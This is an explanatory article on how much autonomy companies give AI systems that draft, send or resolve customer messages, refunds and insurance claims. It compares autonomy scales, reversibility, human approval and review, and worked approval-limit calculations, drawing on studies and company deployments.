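# How much autonomy to give AI systems that draft, send or resolve customer communications

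## What it means for an AI to draft, send or resolve

Customer communications are messages between an organisation and the people it serves, such as questions about an order, complaints, refund requests and insurance claims. Employees used to read and answer nearly all of them. Many organisations now give part of this work to large language models, which are AI systems that respond to text by writing text. Some also connect the model to their order, payment or claims software so that it can do what its replies promise. People disagree about how much of this an AI should do with no person involved, and the answer depends a good deal on whether the AI is drafting, sending or resolving. Drafting means writing a reply for a person to send. Sending means delivering a reply to the customer. Resolving means changing the customer's position by paying, refusing, cancelling or settling.

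Call centres have long called their human staff "agents", and the AI industry now uses the same word for software. Here, a representative is always a human customer service employee, including one who handles claims at an insurer. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no agreed definition of an AI agent. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. For customer service, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that can take actions through software tools, such as sending a message or issuing a refund. This definition leaves open whether a person has to agree first, which is the point in dispute.

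### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken. The AI classes the message as a complaint about damaged goods, then looks up the order and the shop's returns policy. So far nobody outside the shop has seen anything, and the shop has taken on no new obligation to the customer. A mistake at this stage does no harm by itself, but if the AI has pulled up the wrong order, everything it does next will be wrong too.

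Then the AI drafts a reply with an apology, a promise of $180 and a line saying the customer need not return the machine. The draft sits in a queue where a representative can edit or delete it before the customer sees anything. Drafts are easy to take back, but they can do harm. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, that an AI which only gives advice can still make people's decisions worse. A representative with forty messages waiting may well send a fluent draft that misstates the policy.

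Once the AI sends the reply, the shop has promised the customer $180 and told her she can throw the machine away, which she may do that evening. The shop can send a correction, but that doesn't remove the first message, and whether the first message binds the shop is a legal question.

Last, the AI refunds the customer $180 through the payment system. If the refund was a mistake, the shop has to ask for the money back or find a way to charge her again, and it may decide that $180 is not worth a dispute.

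An AI system can send a reply without resolving the issue, or resolve the issue without sending a reply, and the order in which it does them matters. If it sends a reply promising a payment and the payment then fails, the customer doesn't get the promised money. Lassiter and Bent give a similar example of an AI agent that handles a shop's returns by confirming that the item has come back, restocking it and refunding the customer. On some attempts it does all three, and on others it only pays the refund. The order of the steps also affects which problems remain if the agent is interrupted halfway.

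The second case is an insurance claim. A policyholder reports $3,000 of water damage to a kitchen floor, with photographs and a plumber's invoice. The AI can read the file and the policy, and it could pay the claim or refuse it. It might refuse on the grounds that the pipe had leaked slowly for months and the policy covers only sudden damage. The insurer loses $3,000 if the AI pays wrongly, but a wrong refusal means that a household that has paid its premiums gets no money to repair its floor.

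The claim also shows a difference that the coffee machine does not. An AI needs a payment tool to pay a customer, but it can make any decision against the customer, such as denying a refund, a claim or a cancellation, just by sending a message, because the customer will take "we cannot cover this damage" as the decision. A company that withholds the payment tool and believes it has limited its AI to correspondence has therefore still let it turn people down.

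### Autonomy, range of actions, capability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. People often call an AI system "more autonomous" when they mean that it is cleverer or has access to more software, but the paper treats these as separate properties. Designers choose the level of autonomy, and the same model with the same tools can run at any level.

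An AI agent's autonomy is separate from the range of actions open to it, which Feng and colleagues call "agency" and tie largely to the agent's tools. They imagine an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, so it has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The customer service equivalent is an unsupervised bot that can only tell people where their parcel is. An AI that can reach the shop's whole payment system but needs a representative's approval before moving any money has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

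*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between an agent's impact and the oversight over it, and tries to measure both from source code. Three raters scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They judged that the agents in seven of the ten never consult a person, but these were mostly tools for developers, so the share is weak evidence about customer service. The raters agreed more on how the software involves a person (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) than on what actions it can take (0.30). Those actions are hard to determine even from the code, because developers add their own tools. A company that buys such software from a vendor may know even less about what the software can do.

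Capability is what the AI can do competently, and permission is how much autonomy the organisation has authorised. Zheng and colleagues give each its own five-step scale. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could sensibly have. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the system goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an office, where an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval.

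ExxonMobil holds two of the systems it uses one level of autonomy below what it thinks they could manage. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole job from a stated goal, but a person supervises the outcomes and approves the consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or undo the installation of the wrong equipment down a well. An insurer could reason the same way about the $3,000 claim and let the AI only recommend a payout, even though it may be able to work one out itself.

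Low capability doesn't rule out high autonomy either. Feng and colleagues observe that a not very capable agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks, as the parcel bot does. To assign an agent's autonomy level, they propose running it on a set of tasks with no help, adding human involvement step by step until it passes some threshold, and basing the level on the help it needed. This test would be useful to a shop with a few thousand old complaints to replay, but it is inconsistent with their own definition of autonomy. It measures how much autonomy the agent could handle, while they define autonomy as what the designers chose to give it.

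A company can also accidentally give an AI system more autonomy than it meant to permit. Cihon and colleagues describe an AutoGen setting that makes the agent ask a person for input after every step. If the developer has also configured an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when no one answers. A manager who had permitted only actions that a person approves could find that the software was acting without approval when staff were too busy to respond.

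### Three scales

The oldest scale that people still cite comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It sets out ten ways to divide the work between a person and a computer. Most later writers condense the original three-page table to one line per level. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts before telling the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if it judges a report necessary at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone, disregards the person and reports nothing.

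Both cases fit the scale fairly easily. A draft reply about the coffee machine is level 4, and a refund that waits for a person's approval is level 5. The distinctions between the highest levels matter when someone tries to check the AI's work, because an insurer, for example, cannot review refusals that its software never reports.

A single number doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different degree. In both running cases, almost any design automates the first two stages heavily, and the argument is about the last two. At one insurer, the AI estimates the damage and a representative decides whether to pay.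 At another, the AI decides and a representative presses the button that releases its decision. Both could tell a regulator that a person takes part in every claim, but a person chooses the outcome only at the first. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, a representative who used to write replies now checks them.

Feng and colleagues base their scale on five roles a person can take. An operator runs the work and uses the AI for parts of it. A collaborator shares the work with the AI and can take over at any moment. A consultant answers questions and gives direction while the AI takes the lead. An approver steps in only when the AI gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop.

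The scale fits customer service awkwardly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In both cases that is the customer, who has no control over the AI. The person with the logs and the stop button works for the company. It makes more sense to read "user" as the representative, as long as one remembers that the scale then leaves out the customer, who has the most to lose.

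| Set-up | Level on the 1978 scale | Representative's role on the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine: the representative asks for a draft, edits and sends it, and refunds by hand | 4 | Operator |
| Coffee machine: the AI prepares the reply and the refund and waits for a click | 5 | Approver |
| Coffee machine: the AI replies and refunds at once, then notifies a representative | 7 | Observer |
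| Water damage: the AI estimates the repair cost while the representative judges whether the policy applies | 4, for the amount only | Collaborator |
| Water damage: the AI settles the claim after 24 hours unless a representative objects | 6 | No clear match |
| Water damage: the AI refuses the claim, and a representative sees the file only on request | 8 | Observer |

The fifth row has no clear match because an approver has to give approval and an observer can only shut down the whole system. Neither role lets a person stop one settlement while a hundred others go through without approval.

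### Whether anyone can take it back

None of these scales covers much of what happens when the action turns out to be wrong. Reversibility is how much of an action's effect someone can undo, including who can undo it, at what cost and how quickly. The most important point for customer service, made in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), is that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it. A $180 refund is as hard to recover when a representative approved it as when nobody did.

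Their scale for the range of actions follows from this. At the lowest level, an AI only reasons and drafts from material that someone gives it. At the second it uses harmless internal tools, and at the third it reads from outside systems. The fourth level covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. Final submissions, changes to an official record, and payments are hard to undo, so they belong on the fifth. That level includes paying for the coffee machine, and also a decision on the $3,000 claim once it is in the insurer's records.

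How easily the effects of an email can be undone depends on who receives it. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose AI sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They class that email as reversible, partly because a human recipient can spot an error. This is reasonable inside an organisation, since a clerk who gets the wrong file will pass it on. But a customer has no way to know that a message misstates the shop's policy, and if the mistake is in her favour, she has little reason to ask.

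Zheng and colleagues write that reversibility falls as autonomy rises, which appears to contradict Safin and Balta, but the two claims can be reconciled. Zheng and colleagues are describing what organisations permit at each level of autonomy. Under supervision, an action should have a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard, while at higher levels the agent may do things that nobody can reverse. They also say that reversibility depends on the application, and contrast a change to stored code, which a programmer can roll back, with a command to a chemical plant. Autonomy still matters, as their drilling-data system shows. They call its repairs reversible but say that unsupervised repairs can corrupt data downstream. An unsupervised repair is no harder to undo, but more has happened by the time somebody notices. Similarly, a shop can probably absorb one mistaken $180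 refund, but a fault that runs all weekend may produce several hundred of them.

Designers can also replace an action that is hard to undo with one that is easy to undo. Safin and Balta call this write staging. For example, the AI creates a pending refund, which someone can discard without trace, and the money moves only when a further step confirms it. They also describe building limits into the tool itself, so that a refund tool rejects any amount over $200 regardless of the model's output. This is more dependable than instructing the model, because the limit holds even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Companies often use such a figure as an approval limit, the amount or condition above which an action waits for a person to approve it.

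Autonomy and range of actions are separate by definition, but Safin and Balta argue that in practice a designer cannot choose them separately. The more an agent works alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its actions have to stay within what it can do reliably. They add that European data-protection and AI law also restricts what an agent can do alone, by requiring human involvement in some decisions.

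### When a person can step in

Forms of oversight differ mainly in when they happen, and in what follows if nobody does anything.

Prior approval comes earliest, since a person must accept the action before it takes effect. If the representative is at lunch, the coffee machine refund waits. Safin and Balta's version is the checkpoint, a pause at the same step every time, however confident the AI is. Feng and colleagues would let users specify in advance which actions need approval, but they concede that it is hard for an agent to reliably tell which other actions are consequential. They also worry that approval may turn into rubber-stamping.

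With a delay for a veto, the AI queues the settlement, which goes through unless a representative stops it within a set time, perhaps an hour or a day. This requires staging, since there has to be a pending version to cancel, and it requires someone to check the queue. An overloaded team will let through actions that would have piled up under prior approval. Whether that is worse than a backlog depends on whether the customer is waiting for money or about to receive a wrongful refusal.

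In later review, the action takes effect at once, and a person checks all actions or a sample of them afterwards. A reviewer who finds a mistake in the coffee machine refund can correct the policy file or the AI's instructions so that later refunds are correct, but can fix the mistake for that customer only as far as the action can be reversed. Reviewers who check only a sample will also miss most individual errors, though they may notice a pattern.

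The last of the four is appeal by the customer, the only one that the company does not start. A policyholder whose claim the AI refused asks someone to look again. To do so, she has to know that she can appeal, suspect that the decision was wrong, and have the time and stamina to argue. People who receive too much money rarely appeal, so a company learns this way almost only about errors against customers, and only when those customers complain. Safin and Balta mention appeal once, as a costly way to reverse a completed filing, but it may be the only way to reverse the refusal of a claim.

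Escalation, passing a case from the AI to a representative, can happen at any of these points. The AI, the customer or a rule such as an approval limit may prompt it. Safin and Balta report that in the document-sorting system, a person at first approved every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers removed that checkpoint, and now only cases where its confidence falls below a threshold go to a person. That works if the AI's confidence is low when it is wrong. An AI that has confidently misread the policy on slow leaks will refuse the claim without escalating it.

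A company has to choose a mix of drafting, sending and resolving for each task its AI can do, and there are four seriously defended positions on how to choose. The first is that a person should approve every message and decision before it takes effect. The second is to set autonomy separately for each action, with more freedom where a mistake is small and easy to undo. The third is to let the AI act and have people check its work afterwards. The fourth is to leave refusals and sensitive cases to people, however much the AI does elsewhere.

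## The case for a person approving every message and decision

Supporters of this position want the AI only to prepare messages and decisions. A person would approve and release each one, even a one-line message about a late parcel.

### The argument

Supporters of human approval regard sending a message as making a commitment, because the message goes out in the company's name and customers act on it. They think an organisation should not make commitments that nobody in it has read.

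Somebody also has to answer for the decision. A representative who refuses the $3,000 claim for water damage can give the policyholder reasons, admit a mistake and change the outcome. An AI can write a fluent explanation, but nobody can discipline it or hold it to what it wrote. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, which describes how the insurer handles small claims in Australia, quotes an executive who says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional".

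A representative who approves a decision sees it while there is still time to stop it. A critic could reply that the company is responsible regardless of who makes the decision, and that it could name one manager to answer for the whole system. But a manager who answers for ten thousand decisions has probably seen none of them and can only explain the rules. This argument for individual approval holds as long as the representative has the time and authority to say no. Someone who clears 400 decisions a day, and whose supervisor complains when the queue is slow, will be blamed for the AI's mistakes without having had much chance to prevent them.

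Supporters also point out that an AI cannot know what is missing from the record. Suppose the policyholder phoned the day after the flood to say that the pipe had burst overnight, but whoever took the call never recorded it. The file then holds photographs of a stained floor and nothing that contradicts the theory of a slow leak. Software can spot a missing invoice because someone can list the documents a claim needs, but it is much harder to spot a gap that nobody anticipated. A representative might remember the call, or find the invoice odd and ring the plumber. However, an approver who reads only the file or a summary of it is no better placed than the AI, so this argument mainly supports approval by someone who can make enquiries.

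Finally, approval helps a company find the AI's recurring mistakes early. If representatives keep deleting the line about throwing the machine away, the AI has probably misread the returns policy, and the company finds out before any customer has acted on the mistake. Later review can reveal the same mistake, but only after some customers have received the wrong answer.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue more broadly for keeping people in control. They reviewed research, product marketing and industry surveys to identify 14 values that AI agents might serve or damage, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each fares as people hand over more control. They conclude that risks to people rise with the agent's autonomy. Errors compound when one step feeds the next, and an agent with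 access to a bank account could drain it. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and it took people comparing different warning systems to find the error. A representative reading a single file has no second source to check it against.

Their conclusion covers less of customer service than the title suggests. They define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance, which is the highest of their five levels. At the level below, people decide which tools are available, and the agent chooses which to use, when and how. An AI that looked up the coffee machine order and paid the refund unaided would belong there, and Mitchell and colleagues don't call for a ban on it. They think such semi-autonomous systems can offer a better balance of risk and benefit,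 depending on the task and on how people take part. They mention customer support as a place where software might treat people more evenly than staff whose moods vary. Their reasoning gives a company grounds for caution whenever it hands over control, but they did not measure how often agents fail or show that a $180 refund is risky enough to need a person every time.

### Who works this way

Some American health systems, including UC San Diego Health and Stanford Health Care, have used software to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician then edits and sends each draft or discards it. A wrong answer about a drug can injure someone, and a clinician is already professionally responsible for the advice.

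Insurers more often require human approval for decisions than for correspondence. Triglav osiguranje, an insurer in Croatia, uses an AI assistant called Ksenija. According to Bug.hr's *Triglav osiguranje predstavilo digitalna rješenja za bržu uslugu*, Ksenija takes in claims, analyses the documents, compares the data and automatically asks customers for anything missing, but people still make all the decisions. Blašković, in *Triglav osiguranje ubrzava obradu šteta, cilj isplata u tri dana*, reports the same division of work for motor claims and a target of paying within one to three working days. Triglav says it handles claims almost 60% faster than a year earlier, but it also doubled the number of remote damage assessments in that time, so Ksenija alone cannot explain the improvement.

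Triglav keeps a person involved in every claims decision, but no person approves its automatic requests for documents. That exception seems reasonable, since a customer who gets a mistaken request for an invoice loses little. Outside claims, Triglav does not always involve a person in decisions either. In Večernji list's *Triglav klub*, a Triglav director says that customers can buy health insurance over WhatsApp from an AI that handles the conversation, the health questionnaire, the underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone) and the issuing of the policy, with no human intervention.

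Allianz Australia's system, Project Nemo, has been running since July 2025 and handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled during power cuts. Of its seven AI agents, one plans the work and another monitors data security. Three others check that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was a storm at the right time and place, and that nothing suggests fraud. A sixth calculates the payment. The seventh reviews the process and writes a summary for a representative, who decides whether to pay. The AI's part takes less than five minutes. Allianz says that "by design, payout decisions are never automated".

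Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a later account that also covers the Australian system, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that staff are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. It does not repeat that a person decides every payout. Allianz may only have shortened the description, or it may have started paying some claims without prior human approval. It does fully automate some claims elsewhere in the group, including 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025.

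Both accounts use the phrase "human-in-the-loop". In the first, it means that a person makes each payout decision. In the second, it means that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes, which allows review to happen after a decision is made. A customer or regulator who hears the phrase should ask which meaning the company intends.

### Inside a representative's screen

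Drafting tools usually sit beside the chat window. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba built for representatives on its shopping site Taobao. The representatives already had a panel with the customer's details and order history, and a searchable library of standard replies. The AI adds a box that only the representative can see. Early in the chat, the box shows two lines of text, a diagnosis (for example, that the customer is asking about an exchange) and a proposed next step (such as speeding the exchange up). The representative can send the suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat and edit it, or write something else.

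A person who must approve every message can easily send a draft unread. In early 2024 Alibaba ran a four-week trial with 5,940 representatives who had less than a year's experience, and gave about half of them, chosen at random, a tool that drafted replies. On an average day, a representative with the tool sent a draft unedited in about 22% of chats and edited one in about 7%. Unedited sending rose steadily over the four weeks, while editing stayed roughly level. The representatives may have been learning which drafts they could trust, or they may have stopped reading them closely, and the log records the same click in both cases. Edits can therefore help a company find faults in the drafts, but the lack of an edit does not show that anybody found the draft correct.

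Access to the tool cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8.2% and chat length by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose slightly. But access made no measurable difference to how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

Newer tools prepare actions as well as messages. *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, announces AI agents that pull up an order, calculate the refund and start the return while a representative deals with the customer. AWS says the agents carry out tasks on the representative's behalf. A company that wants prior approval would need to find out which of those tasks need the representative's approval and which go ahead just because a representative is in the conversation.

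### What drafting did for 5,172 representatives

The most influential study of drafting is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It uses data on 5,172 representatives who answered technical questions for a large company selling business software. The AI monitored each chat and suggested replies in real time, but the representatives remained responsible for the conversation and could edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the tool to different people at different times, so the researchers could compare representatives who had it with those who did not have it yet. This comparison is weaker evidence than Alibaba's random assignment, because the company may have had reasons for choosing who went first, but the study covers a longer period.

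With the tool, representatives resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Each chat took less time, representatives handled more chats per hour, and the share they resolved successfully rose a little. Less skilled and less experienced representatives resolved 30% more issues per hour, and those with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. But the most skilled and experienced worked only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

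Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI spreads the habits of good representatives to weaker ones, and two of their findings fit that explanation. Less skilled representatives began to write more like skilled ones. When the software broke down, representatives who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned something. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which representatives had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data.

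Customers also wrote more politely and were less likely to ask for a supervisor, and fewer of the newer representatives left their jobs.

This result supports prior approval because it suggests that a company can keep a person in charge of every message and still get a substantial gain in output from AI drafting, at least where many of its staff are new. The model used was GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so today's drafts may well help more, though they may also lead more people to stop checking.

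A person stood between the AI and the customer in every chat, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had sent its replies itself. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that approval is necessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the combined performance of representative and AI, and the 15% figure doesn't show how many bad suggestions the representatives stopped or how much harm those suggestions would have done. The study is even weaker evidence about AI that resolves cases by paying or refusing, because its customers had questions about software and an "issue resolved" was a problem solved. Someone who gets a wrong answer about software can write in again, whereas the household with the damaged floor may take a wrong refusal as final.

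### What approval costs, and what it depends on

Supporters of this rule accept that customers will wait. Before Project Nemo, Allianz could take four days or more to settle a claim for spoiled food, because the storms that spoil food also damage houses and staff were busy with those claims. Now the AI finishes its part in minutes, and the whole claim takes anywhere from a few hours to a day. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for a person's approval and for the payment. Most customers can wait a day for $250 worth of groceries, but a customer who writes at 11 p.m. about a 6 a.m. flight needs an answer sooner. Under this rule, she won't get one in time unless the company has staff working overnight.

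Competitors may not accept the same drawbacks of human review. According to tportal's *AI mijenja osiguranje*, Triglav's rival Croatia osiguranje fully automates 36% of its more than 50,000 comprehensive motor claims a year. That is at least 18,000 claims of a type that a person still decides at Triglav. Croatia osiguranje leaves complex assessments to experts, and its head of AI says the technology is not yet reliable enough to estimate the full extent and cost of a repair by itself.

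The staff time needed to approve drafts depends on how carefully people read them. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a day, and takes five minutes to answer each by hand, would need about 83 hours of staff time a day. If representatives instead spent a minute checking each AI draft, it would need about 17. At ten seconds a draft it would need less than three, but nobody can compare a reply with the order and the returns policy in ten seconds. So the easiest way for a manager to save more money is to let staff check less carefully.

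The case for approving every message depends on whether approvers really check. Suppose 30 of those 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake. If representatives catch nine in ten, three bad messages go out. If they catch one in ten, 27 go out, even though the company has delayed its replies, paid staff to review them and recorded a person's approval of every one. Experimenters have tested how well reviewers catch errors like these, and their results matter more here than arguments about who should be responsible.

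Studies of drafting tools give some cause for concern that people will trust the AI too much. *Generative AI at Work* found that top representatives followed the AI's suggestions more and more, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Alibaba's top performers also did worse with the tool, but Ni and colleagues doubt that too much trust was the cause, since these representatives used the tool less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted the way they juggled several chats at once. Mitchell and colleagues say that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. If so, approvers will be less likely to look for the remaining mistakes as the drafts improve, which will make their approval less reliable.

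Requiring approval for every message may make this worse. A representative who has just approved 200 accurate parcel updates has had little reason to keep checking, and may not look closely if the next item is the refusal of a $3,000 claim.

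## The case for setting autonomy by the action

Supporters of this position want a person to approve an action in advance only if it is hard to undo or would be costly if wrong. They would take the 200 parcel updates out of the representative's queue and leave the refused claim in it. The AI could also refund a $15 mug without approval, but a large refund would wait for a person.

Supporters of setting autonomy by the action agree that a person can stop a mistake the AI would have let through. They object to requiring approval for everything because staff have limited time and attention, and a company that spends both on parcel updates has less left for claims.

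### Who recommends it and who sells it

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives roughly this advice to organisations that use AI agents. A minister announced the first version at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

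IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends partly on how easily a change can be reversed, and a change that creates further obligations, such as a sale or a contract, is harder to reverse. The likelihood of error depends partly on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

IMDA then suggests having a person approve high-stakes decisions, including actions that may create legal liability, and irreversible actions. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

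IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include "sending communications" and "making payments". A company that took this list literally would have a person approve every parcel update. IMDA presumably doesn't intend that, since it says elsewhere that continuous human oversight of everything becomes impractical at scale, and it describes one arrangement in which only payments above a predefined amount need approval. But the list includes no test for when an irreversible action is too minor to need approval.

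One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company set autonomy by the type of request. Dayos, which automates office work, uses an AI agent for its own staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent takes no part in the last 10%, which includes security changes.

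Dayos puts requests for access to systems in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access from someone who should not have had it, but that person may already have read a salary file. Anyone who sorts actions by reversibility needs to consider what people may do before the reversal, as well as whether the software can undo the action.

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describes a similar arrangement. Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI decides within boundaries and escalates anything beyond them. For example, it might approve expenses up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person. Reavis offers the scale as a draft and leaves open whether a system should have a single level or a different one for each thing it can do.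 Supporters of setting autonomy by the action would choose different levels. Reavis also estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations using AI agents decide on autonomy case by case and have no technical means of enforcing its limits. If he is right, many companies that say they match autonomy to risk do not do so systematically.

Companies can now buy software that sets the AI's autonomy by the action. On 30 November 2026 AWS announced Resolutions, a feature of its customer service software. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, gives the example of a customer who received the wrong item. The AI verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It escalates only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance, or if the case needs human judgement. Clubic's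 *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel* adds that the customer gets progress updates, and that if the customer gets in touch again, a representative can see exactly where the case stands.

The tools that AWS announced a year earlier assisted a representative, but Resolutions can handle a refund under the limit without one.

A fixed limit is a more dependable trigger for escalation than the need for human judgement. Software can compare $180 with a limit and get the same answer every time. The need for human judgement has to be noticed first, and if the AI is responsible for noticing it, it may miss the cases it has misunderstood. This is one reason to prefer limits based on amounts and fixed conditions, as IMDA does.

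Supporters of universal approval will object that nobody at the company has read the message that goes with a $60 refund, but somebody chose the limit and can answer for it. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer quoted in Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, describes people as "on the loop" when they define what agents may do. Reavis would require more senior approval for more autonomy. A business owner could authorise a system in which people approve each action, but a formal review board might have to authorise one that acts alone within boundaries. Zheng and colleagues say that once people stop supervising each step, failures come more often from the design than from the execution. Pointing to whoever set the limit works well for money, since a manager can defend having risked $60 on a refund, but less well for a refused claim, where the manager can still only explain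 the rules.

### When an approval is worth its cost

A company that agrees to set autonomy by the action still has to decide where to put the limit. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offers a method for a similar choice. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read an email the user had opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to put a meeting in her calendar. LookOut could do nothing, ask her, or prepare the appointment without asking. Horvitz proposed that such a system should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

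Scheduling an appointment is better than doing nothing if the probability that the user wants it is above a threshold. The threshold is the harm of an unwanted appointment divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If an unwanted appointment annoys her three times as much as a wanted one helps her, the system should act only when it is more than 75% sure she wants it.

Asking the user whether she wants a meeting usually bothers her less than a needless appointment would, but it helps her less than finding a wanted appointment already made. This normally produces two thresholds for the probability that she wants a meeting. The system should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one. In a patent filed the same year, Horvitz calls two of these options "automatic action" and "suggested action with user approval", which are close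 to the choices a customer service manager now faces.

There is an important difference, though. LookOut put its question to the one person who knew the answer. A representative who approves the refusal of the $3,000 claim doesn't know whether the pipe burst overnight, and may approve a mistake. The same reasoning therefore needs an extra term when a company applies it to customer service. It uses five quantities:

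- p is the chance that the AI's action is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- u is the share of that loss that someone later recovers.
- q is the chance that a reviewer catches the error.
- c is the cost of the review.

If the AI acts alone, the average loss per action is p × L × (1 − u). If a reviewer checks first, only the errors she misses go ahead, so the average loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L × (1 − u), but the company has also spent c. The difference between the two losses is what the review saves. Prior approval pays when

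p × q × L × (1 − u) > c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI is wrong 4% of the time (p), reviewers catch half of its errors (q), and each review costs $2. Each review then has a 2% chance (p × q) of catching an error, so it is worth two cents for every dollar of permanent loss that a mistake would cause.

| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Share recovered (u) | Average saving from a review | Worth $2? |
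|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a delivery | $5 | 80% | $0.02 | No |
| $40 refund | $40 | 0% | $0.80 | No |
| $180 refund for the coffee machine | $180 | 0% | $3.60 | Yes |
| Refusal of the $3,000 claim | $3,000 | 10% | $54 | Yes |

For refunds the shop can't recover, the saving reaches $2 when the refund is $100, so on these figures $100 is the right approval limit.

A full day's savings show why supporters think universal approval is wasteful. Suppose the shop's AI handles 900 delivery replies, 90 refunds of $40 and 10 refunds of $180 in a day. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $2,000 and prevent an average of $126 in losses. Reviewing only the ten large refunds would cost $20 and prevent $36. The other 990 reviews would cost $1,980 to prevent $90 in losses. A representative with ten refunds to check may also read them more carefully than one with 1,000 messages, which would raise q.

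The limit should also change with the case. If the AI is wrong about 10% of refunds on accounts that customers opened the same day, the limit should be $40. If it is wrong about 1% of refunds for parcels that the courier has recorded as lost, the limit can be $400. IMDA's advice to seek approval for unusual behaviour also makes sense, because an action that looks out of place is more likely to be wrong.

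The cost of a review includes the cost of the delay to the customer and of reviewers' mistakes when they block a correct refund. If no one can review a refund until morning, and the wait costs the customer another $4, c rises to $6 and the overnight limit rises to $300. Horvitz's thresholds moved in a similar way. As a user became more rushed, failing to help her did more harm, so the probability required for LookOut to act fell.

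The approval limit rises when reviewers get worse. If they catch only 10% of errors instead of 50%, it goes from $100 to $500, and the coffee machine refund goes out unchecked. This happens because the formula only compares the value of a particular check with its cost, and a check that misses nine errors in ten is rarely worth $2. The higher limit doesn't show that the AI handles $499 refunds well. The shop may do better to make the AI more accurate, stop it from paying large refunds, or improve the review.

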